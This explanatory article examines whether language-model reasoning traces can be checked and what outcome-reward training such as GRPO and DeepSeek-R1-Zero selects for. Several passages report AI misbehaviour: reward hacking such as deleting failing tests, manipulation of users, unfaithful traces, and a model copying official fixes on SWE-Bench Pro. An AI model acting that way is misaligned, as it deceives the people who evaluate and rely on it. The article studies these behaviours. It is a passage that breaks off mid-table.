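# Can the written reasoning of language models be checked, and can training on final answers supervise it?

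## Reasoning traces, answer checks and what makes a step checkable

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, developers have trained these models to write long traces, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. A trace looks much like a pupil's written working, and people read it for similar reasons. They want to find the mistake when an answer is wrong, or to decide whether to trust an answer that they cannot judge on its own. Whether a trace is reliable enough for these uses depends on what checking it means and on what the training rewarded.

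### How a model writes a trace

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training raises or lowers those probabilities.

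This loop makes written working useful. Once the model has written "15 × 12 = 180", 180 is part of the input for every later token, and the model does not have to work it out again. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at one time, as the model's memory.

Reasoning traces are ordinary text, as Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning*. Special tokens separate the trace from the answer, and software routes the two into separate streams. The model learns in training to keep its reasoning in its own channel, but it can fail to do so. Ronacher reports that older models, with thinking switched off, sometimes wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool, as text for the computer to discard. Companies usually hide the traces of their closed models, and he presumes that a simpler model redacts and summarises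 them for display.

The user does receive the write-up, which is the solution, proof or program that the model produces at the end. A write-up may omit attempts that the model abandoned in the trace, and it may include a tidy justification that appears nowhere in the trace. A reader who finds the write-up sound has therefore learned little about the trace. The gap between the two was smaller in older research. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of school mathematics, the model's response was a single list of steps, the last of which contained the answer.

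### A right answer from two wrong steps

A baker buys 15 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 20 of the eggs. How many are left? Suppose a model writes this trace:

1. 15 boxes of 12 eggs make 170 eggs.
2. 170 eggs minus the 20 broken ones leaves 160 eggs.

The write-up then reads "160 eggs are left", which is correct. But 15 × 12 is 180, not 170, and 170 − 20 is 150, not 160. The final answer is right only because the two errors cancel. Real models produce traces like this. Uesato and colleagues print one about a man who changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day. The model gets the right answer, 12 masks for two days, but its reasoning includes the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

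People who ask whether reasoning like this is correct tend to mix up four questions. The most familiar is whether each step is valid. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. Both lines about the eggs are erroneous by this definition, because the multiplication is false and the subtraction ends in a true statement that does not follow from 170 minus 20. If the model had subtracted correctly, it would have written 150, which follows from the previous line but is false, and it is hard to say whether that step would be right or wrong. The paper avoids this difficulty by labelling the whole trace up to each point instead of the single step, so a trace that contains an error stays erroneous however it continues. Uesato and colleagues' human graders followed much the same rule. They marked the first major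 mistake, and every step after it counted as incorrect.

A trace can also be sufficient, meaning that a reader can recover the answer from it alone. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for this by deleting the final answer wherever it appears in the trace and giving the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if the model reaches the same answer both times. The egg trace is flawed but contains all three numbers from the question, so a reader who redoes the arithmetic can get 160, though a reader who trusts the 170 will get 150. The trace "multiply the boxes by the eggs in each, then take away the broken ones" contains nothing false, but it gives no numbers, so a reader without the question can't recover the answer. Yu and colleagues call their test permissive because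 a trace can pass with necessary steps missing.

None of this shows that the model used what it wrote. A trace is causally important if the answer depends on it, which one can test by cutting the trace short and forcing the model to answer early. If 160 is as probable after three words as after the whole trace, the rest of the trace did not affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from question to answer, one through the trace and one bypassing it. The trace may contain all the necessary information even if the answer comes by the other route. There is some reason to suspect this in the egg example, since 170 − 20 is 150 and the model may have got 160 from elsewhere, but the text alone is not enough to tell.

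Faithfulness is a stricter requirement still, because the trace must state what led the model to its answer. It need not report every internal operation, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires it to identify the factors that mattered and describe correctly how they relate. A trace can be causally important without being faithful. In one of the paper's examples, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. The trace gives the longest side as 16, then adds up the perimeter using the correct length, 13, without mentioning a correction. Some computation outside the text replaced the number. The paper notes that the answer may still have depended on the trace, because writing out a step for the longest side could have helped the model reach the answer even though the figure was wrong.

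A trace can also be faithful without being valid. If the model did get 170 from its multiplication and then made a mistake in the subtraction, the egg trace accurately records bad arithmetic. Barez and colleagues list soundness as a mark of a faithful explanation, but they concede that it is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. It seems clearer to keep validity and faithfulness separate. How convincing a trace sounds does not count towards its faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this point and adds that researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, which can give different results.

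These properties also differ in who can check them. A competent reader can check validity and sufficiency with only the text and perhaps the question. Testing causal importance requires rerunning the model on a shortened trace, and testing faithfulness requires experimenting with the prompt or examining the network's internals. A user who sees only a summary of the trace cannot check any of the four.

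### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model responds to a question, often many times over, something scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The score is the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. With x for the question and y for the final answer, the usual form is

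R(x, y) = 1 if y is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A process reward scores the individual steps of the reasoning and adds the scores up:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

where each r is the score for one step, given the question and everything written up to that point.

Those step scores come from human annotators or from a process reward model, which is a model trained to score steps. An outcome reward needs only an answer key (a known correct answer or a set of tests) and an answer check, a program that compares the result with the key regardless of how the model reached it. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

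The egg trace earns the full outcome reward of 1. Under a process reward that gives one point for each step at which the trace is still free of error, it earns 0, while a correct two-step trace earns 2. REINFORCE, the simplest of the training algorithms that Bista sets out, takes one number, the reward minus a baseline, and applies it to every token in the response. A right answer therefore makes every token more probable, including the false "170 eggs". This is the problem of credit assignment. A single score at the end has to supervise hundreds of tokens, and it doesn't show which of them helped.

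### Where answer keys come from

An outcome reward is only as practical as its answer check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Preparation can widen the gap. Once someone has worked out the answer to a competition problem or written thorough tests for a programming exercise, a computer can check any number of attempts. Wei argues that a task is easy to train on when people agree on what a good solution is, checks are fast and can run in parallel, and the result closely tracks quality. It also helps if the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

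School mathematics and code fit this description well. Every answer in the dataset that Uesato and colleagues used is an integer, so comparing two strings of digits is enough. For code, the reward can be the fraction of tests that the program passes. But a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail the comparison, and a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. "Mathematics" here means problems with a short final answer. A long proof has no such answer to compare with a key, so *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) classes proofs as less verifiable.

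Legal argument is harder to check because competent lawyers can disagree about the right answer. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) illustrates this with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but whether it covers a toy car or a war-memorial tank is open to dispute. Some parts of the law, such as filing deadlines and tax computations, do have determinate answers that a program can check. But even when a court's decision supplies an answer key, comparing answers with it misses much of what matters. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of two traces that both predict a court will dismiss a claim for an insurance payout. Only one considers whether the event met the policy's conditions for an accident. Lawyers would find that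 trace more useful, but a check against the court's order would give both the same score.

A research plan has no answer key. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that a single research question can have many valid plans, and that judging a plan takes expert review, which nobody can provide at the scale that training requires. Waiting for results is no substitute for review, because an idea can take much longer to test than to propose. Wei's example is a new diet, "eat only bison and broccoli", which would take years to test.

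### What rewarding answers might select for

Reward hacking means earning a high training score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure, as when a coding model deletes the tests that its program would fail. Training does not correct this by itself because it reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces such behaviour to a mismatch between the stated objective and the designers' intention. The egg trace is a borderline case because it gives the number 160 without arithmetic that a pupil could follow, and it is unclear whether the developer wanted both.

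On an optimistic view, training on answers alone should favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that mathematical problems have a large space of possible solutions, which makes it difficult to reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The algorithm they analyse samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Let p be the share of responses with a correct trace, α the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an incorrect trace. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. The expected reward for a correct trace exceeds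 this average by (1 − p)(α − β), and that for an incorrect trace falls below it by p(α − β). The algorithm also divides by the spread of the rewards, which does not change the signs. As long as α is larger than β, and the group is large enough for stable averages, training makes correct traces more common.

As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of the traces are correct, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the average reward is 0.42. Correct traces earn 0.48 more than that on average, and incorrect ones earn 0.12 less.

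The same numbers show why someone might hold the pessimistic view that training selects for anything that ends in the right answer. Out of 100 responses, 18 reach the right answer by a correct trace and 24 by an incorrect one. More than half of the rewarded responses therefore contain bad reasoning, and each is reinforced as much as a sound one. The theorem is about averages, and β averages over every way of going wrong. If one of those ways is a reliable shortcut, perhaps a memorised pattern that gives the right answer 95% of the time, its expected reward is 0.53 above the overall average of 0.42, and training favours it over sound reasoning. If the answer does not depend on the trace at all, α and β are equal, and the reward makes sound steps neither more nor less likely.

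How well a check on the final answer supervises the reasoning therefore depends largely on how many flawed lines of reasoning lead to the right answer. Few do in the egg problem, because the errors have to cancel exactly. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a court will dismiss a claim, a random guess is right half the time. Uesato and colleagues expected rewards for correct answers to encourage sound reasoning more in mathematics than in other domains, where bad behaviour may itself raise the score. Their example is manipulation, which can increase users' reported satisfaction.

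## OpenAI o1: where longer reasoning raises accuracy

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and described it as a model that thinks before it answers. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that in mid-2023 a research project called "RLSlow" gave the first results that made him confident OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown (2026), another OpenAI researcher, argues that there was room to spend far more on each answer, because training costs had grown rapidly while a ChatGPT answer without reasoning still cost less than a cent.

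### The scores and the two curves

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model without such training, on tests including these four. AIME is a 15-question mathematics competition paper for strong American high-school students. Codeforces runs programming contests and gives entrants chess-style ratings. GPQA Diamond has hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects.

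| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

OpenAI at first released only o1-preview to the public, which solved fewer than half of the AIME problems. o1 solved 93% when OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers to each problem and chose among them with a learned scoring function.

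Two charts in the same post plot o1's AIME accuracy, one against the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computing power used for thinking during the test. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added 5 points, going from 40% to 60% would take sixteen times the computing power.

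OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes. It also did not disclose the model's size, the training problems or the reward, and described the method only as a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm". DeepSeek published a training method of this kind a few months later.

Users can now choose a point on the second curve through a product setting, usually called reasoning effort. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rises from 67.1% to 76.3% when the effort goes from 25 to 100. The higher setting uses about 2.5 times as many tokens, so the score rises by roughly seven percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles.

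Newer models soon surpassed these scores. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model it is named after has a Codeforces rating of 3,471 and scores 90.9% on GPQA Diamond. In mathematics, researchers now use FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder than AIME's. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

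### Why OpenAI hid the trace

OpenAI showed users of o1 a model-written summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. The company said it wanted to monitor the trace, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the trace to comply with policies or please readers, and it did not want to show users a trace without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the trace.

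Pachocki now writes that OpenAI hid the trace mainly to protect it from supervision in the long term, and that preventing distillation (training rival models on o1's output) was secondary. The 2024 post does not rank these motives. Outsiders could not check o1's steps, and much of what researchers know about the contents of long traces comes from open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.

### Three ways a longer trace can help

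The simplest explanation for why longer reasoning raises accuracy is that it gives the model more computation. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before answering does 5,000 more rounds of computation than one that answers immediately. If this were the whole explanation, the content of the reasoning would not matter.

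*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested this by stopping models partway through a trace and making them answer. Replacing the partial trace with an equally long piece of reasoning from a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, so the content clearly matters. But some of the loss probably came from the replacement misleading the models, because random tokens lowered accuracy less.

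A trace can also store intermediate results, such as the 180 eggs, so that the model need not work them out twice. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this separately from planning. Models turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then finished in one of three ways: answering straight from the plan, working through it in writing, or passing it to an external program to execute. On many of the mathematics and logic datasets, most of the benefit of a trace came from working through the plan rather than from having one. The external program did better still in most settings, which suggests that the trace served largely as scratch paper for calculations.

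The third possibility is that a longer trace gives the model a chance to notice and fix mistakes. OpenAI says that o1 learned to do this, and to try another approach when the current one was failing. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Claude to label the reasoning patterns of open models and found that checking answers and backtracking contributed a good deal to correct solutions in mathematics.

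However, longer reasoning often fails to correct a mistake. Carlon and colleagues took unfinished Qwen traces that were heading for a wrong answer. Depending on the test, 20–30% ended in the right answer when the model had to answer immediately, and 27–38% did after a long continuation. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations kept the original wrong answer.

### Mathematics compared with other subjects

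The gains appeared uneven even in OpenAI's own release. Human raters who compared anonymous responses preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. They preferred GPT-4o for personal writing, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. Long traces may help mainly where answers can be checked.

The best-known related evidence appeared in the same month as o1-preview, but it concerns older models that researchers only prompted to reason step by step. Sprague and colleagues searched the papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared such prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracing a path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy was 56.8% with step-by-step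 reasoning and 56.1% without it.

They found the same division in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

This does not quite show that checkability determines whether a trace helps. One of the datasets on which a trace barely helped asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. That question has an answer key, so a program can mark it as easily as a sum, but it doesn't involve a chain of steps that are hard to carry out in one go. Sprague and colleagues distinguish between problems that translate naturally into a formal system and problems that do not.

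Reasoning still helps newer models, which have had reinforcement learning on their reasoning, much more in mathematics than in writing. Liu and colleagues compared versions of the same models with and without thinking. With thinking, Qwen3-30B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.9% on AIME 2025, but only from 78.2 to 79.1 on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing. The higher starting score in writing can't fully explain the smaller gain, because the same model gained more than nine points on an easier mathematics test where it started at 88.2%.

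Longer reasoning improves factual recall less consistently. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with and without thinking on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% and reduced its hallucinations. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.9 percentage points and hallucinated more. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points, but its hallucinations rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. If both Gemini figures are shares of all the questions, the model attempted about 42% of them without thinking and 71% with it, and got just under a third of its attempts right each time. Thinking seems to have made it attempt more questions without making its answers much more reliable.

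Gains outside mathematics can still be substantial. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models at several thinking levels on 820 new problems, many of them everyday tasks in analysis, planning and professional communication. Judge models graded responses to 528 of the problems against lists of criteria. The weakest and strongest configurations were about 3 points apart on the paper's ability scale. Going from low to medium thinking added 0.42 points on spatial and intuitive problems, 0.37 on quantitative ones and 0.17 on problems about keeping to constraints. Going from medium to high added the most in logic (0.26) and the least in world knowledge and spatial problems (0.12 to 0.13).

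The pattern is similar when models judge other models' responses. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), only the thinking judge was right in 16.6% of cases that involved reasoning, while only the non-thinking judge was right in 1.7%. In ordinary chat, both judges were right 93.4% of the time.

These results suggest that a long trace can be useful without an answer key, and that having a key doesn't guarantee it will be. The key may matter mainly during training. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and a model trained mostly on mathematics will have learned habits that suit mathematics.

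Liu and colleagues found that traces for writing tasks were mostly planning, with little checking or backtracking. They trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples with traces that included criticism and revision of a draft, and its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 80.7. But training the same model on ordinary distilled examples raised its score to 78.8, so the criticism and revision may account for only about two of the nine points.

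### When more reasoning hurts or is wasted

On some tasks, thinking lowers the score. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes, which a program can mark perfectly. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. *SyntaxBench* attributes the drop to the reasoning trace adding variation in format to tasks that the model can already do.

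Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, which tested whether models can work out what characters in a story believe, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. On the hardest of three tests, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. Effort made little difference on the other two. DeepSeek-R1's errors on the hardest test clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which Gong and colleagues interpret as a collapse of slow thinking.

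Another possible explanation is that some of the models ran out of tokens before they could answer. The experimenters capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and at four or five characters per token that cap falls in just this range. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which fits either explanation.

The evidence that extra reasoning is wasteful is stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort settings on four benchmarks. When they raised GPT-5.6-sol from "high" to "xhigh" on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. However, each task ran only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.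 The waste is clearer on tasks that a model solved at every setting, where the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

Much of the extra work is double-checking. On command-line tasks that it passed at both effort levels, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps at low effort and 12.3 at high effort. Some of it is looking for existing answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects, GPT-5.6-sol opened the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Accuracy that rises with effort can therefore reflect more copying as well as better reasoning.

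How a model distributes its thinking across problems may matter more than how much it thinks in total. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of 125 interactive visual puzzles, raising the reasoning effort helped only some models. Stronger models concentrated their thinking on the hard puzzles, while weaker models thought almost as long about the easy puzzles.

### Budgets and deadlines

Carlon and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the limit on reasoning length. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% with up to 512 tokens, 70.8% with up to 2,048 and 76.6% with up to 8,192. The first 512 tokens added 9.6 percentage points, more than the 5.8 added by raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192.

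When reasoning length is tightly limited, low effort can give more accurate answers than high effort because the model finishes its reasoning. When gpt-oss had completed its reasoning at low or medium effort, its answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from a high-effort trace cut off at the same length. High effort could still be more accurate if the model had time to finish.

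Telling a model its token limit has little effect on how long it reasons. When Carlon and colleagues raised the limit they announced to Qwen from 512 to 16,384 tokens, its median trace on graduate science questions grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. A request to be concise and settle on a usable answer early worked better, raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on the multiple-choice set.

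When there is time for a second attempt, Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only if the answer fails a check. This matched or beat always using the highest effort for every model and benchmark. It was unlikely to do worse, because a task counts as solved if either attempt passes. The more useful finding is that it saved a median of 25.3% on AIME 2026 and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond, counting both attempts.

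The method needs a reliable external check, which many real uses lack. Without one, someone has to choose the effort in advance. When Sun and colleagues let the models choose it from the task description, the results were not consistently better than with randomly assigned effort.

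## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on final answers alone

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method of the kind that OpenAI had not disclosed. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for its final answers, with no example traces to imitate. R1, the version meant for the public, also learned from example traces and other rewards. That September, *Nature* published a revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement.

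DeepSeek did not reward the content of R1-Zero's reasoning, so whatever appeared in that reasoning came either from the base model or from training that rewarded correct answers.

### The training loop

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. DeepSeek put each question into a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, with a pair of tags around each part. The template offers no advice on how to think, such as a reminder to check one's work, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the training would produce without such guidance.

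The questions were 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. A program could check the answer to every question, and the outcome reward was based on that check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess earned the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

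A second reward, for format, required only that the model put its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek did not use a trained model to score R1-Zero's answers or steps, mainly because it found that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in long training runs. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the hope was that the model would learn the intermediate steps by trial and reward.

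### GRPO with eight responses

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls it the dominant algorithm for RLVR. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question.
2. The automatic checks give each response a reward, r.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
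4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight responses, all in the required format, and two reach the right answer. The format reward is the same for all eight, so it can be left out. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73. Each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58.

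Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If only one of the eight responses is right, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the one wrong response gets −2.65. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because the rewards within the group don't differ.

Each response gets a single advantage. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so multiplying it by 1.73 gives every token the same weight, including those in false steps like the ones in the egg trace. Conversely, if a response's reasoning is good until a slip in the last line, all of its good steps get −0.58.

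The full objective adds two brakes. For each question, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β × KL.

Here ρ is the probability of the response under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a correct response's probability once it has risen by 20%, which limits how much one batch of samples can change the model. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model, so R1-Zero could still move far from its starting point over thousands of updates.

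An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from each unfinished response. In principle this helps to separate good tokens from bad ones, because a mistake should lower the prediction at the point where it occurs. DeepSeek objected to the computing resources this requires, and also doubted that the predictions could be accurate for long traces, in which the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well.

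Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. The *Nature* version of the paper puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. That total excludes the cost of the base model.

### What the training changed

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The *Nature* version gives the single-attempt score as 77.9%, about twice the human entrants' average of 37.8%. Accuracy improved most on hard problems. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%, while on the easiest levels it reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there.

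The traces also grew, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. DeepSeek counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The overall increase partly reflects length, since longer traces contain more of most words. The rise of "wait" is better evidence of a change in style, because the traces had been growing for thousands of steps before it became common.

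In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model is partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait", calls this an "aha moment" and goes back to the beginning. DeepSeek presents this as evidence that a model given the right incentives will develop advanced strategies by itself.

According to the supplement, the web pages in the base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a good deal of mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers deliberately, but the base model still had plenty of worked reasoning to draw on before reinforcement learning began. To test whether the method worked without any o1-style traces in the data, DeepSeek also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's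 own instruction-following version. The method can therefore raise scores without long traces from earlier reasoning models, but these scores don't show whether any habit of reflection in the trained model was new.

The starting model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME. Their responses got longer, but mostly through repetition.

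R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read. They mixed languages, perhaps because the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and nothing in the reward discouraged it. R1-Zero's write-ups gave only the final answer, so anyone who wanted to check a solution had to work through the trace. The problem may have varied with the task. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, found little evidence of it in its own testing. R1-Zero scored 14% on those puzzles and R1 scored 15%.

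### How R1 became readable

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, starting again from the base model. It first collected thousands of R1-Zero responses with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate these examples before any reinforcement learning.

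The second stage repeated R1-Zero's training with an extra reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled many responses from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 with correct answers, discarding traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and trained the base model on the whole collection. A final round of reinforcement learning kept the automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic, and used two reward models for everything else. One scored the helpfulness of the write-up alone, and the other scored the harmlessness of both the trace and the write-up. Scoring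 the trace for harmlessness is close to the training that OpenAI had ruled out for o1's trace.

An experiment with the helpfulness model showed why DeepSeek had not used such models to train R1-Zero. Over several hundred training steps, the scores the helpfulness model gave rose while the language model's performance on programming problems fell.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about level with the full version of o1 at 79.2%. Its success rate on hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench test was 34.4%, twice R1-Zero's 17.1%. But R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond's science questions, at 71.5% compared with the 75.8% reported for R1-Zero in the *Nature* version.

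R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. The rewriting led R1 to write "I" more often, because DeepSeek thought users would find that more engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering. R1's traces are easier to follow and check than R1-Zero's, but their fluency is not evidence that the steps are sound.

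*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that by September 2025 other researchers were trying to apply these methods to existing models and to subjects beyond mathematics and coding.

### Base models with many attempts

A large rise in accuracy can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it previously solved only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem.

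Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. To estimate it, one samples n responses, counts the c that are right, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen responses are wrong. If four of ten responses are right, pass@1 is 0.40. For five attempts there are 252 possible choices, and six of them contain only wrong responses, so pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 0.98.

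Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that had gone through RLVR, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family and with one Llama model. The trained models won on one attempt and the base models won on many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

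| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
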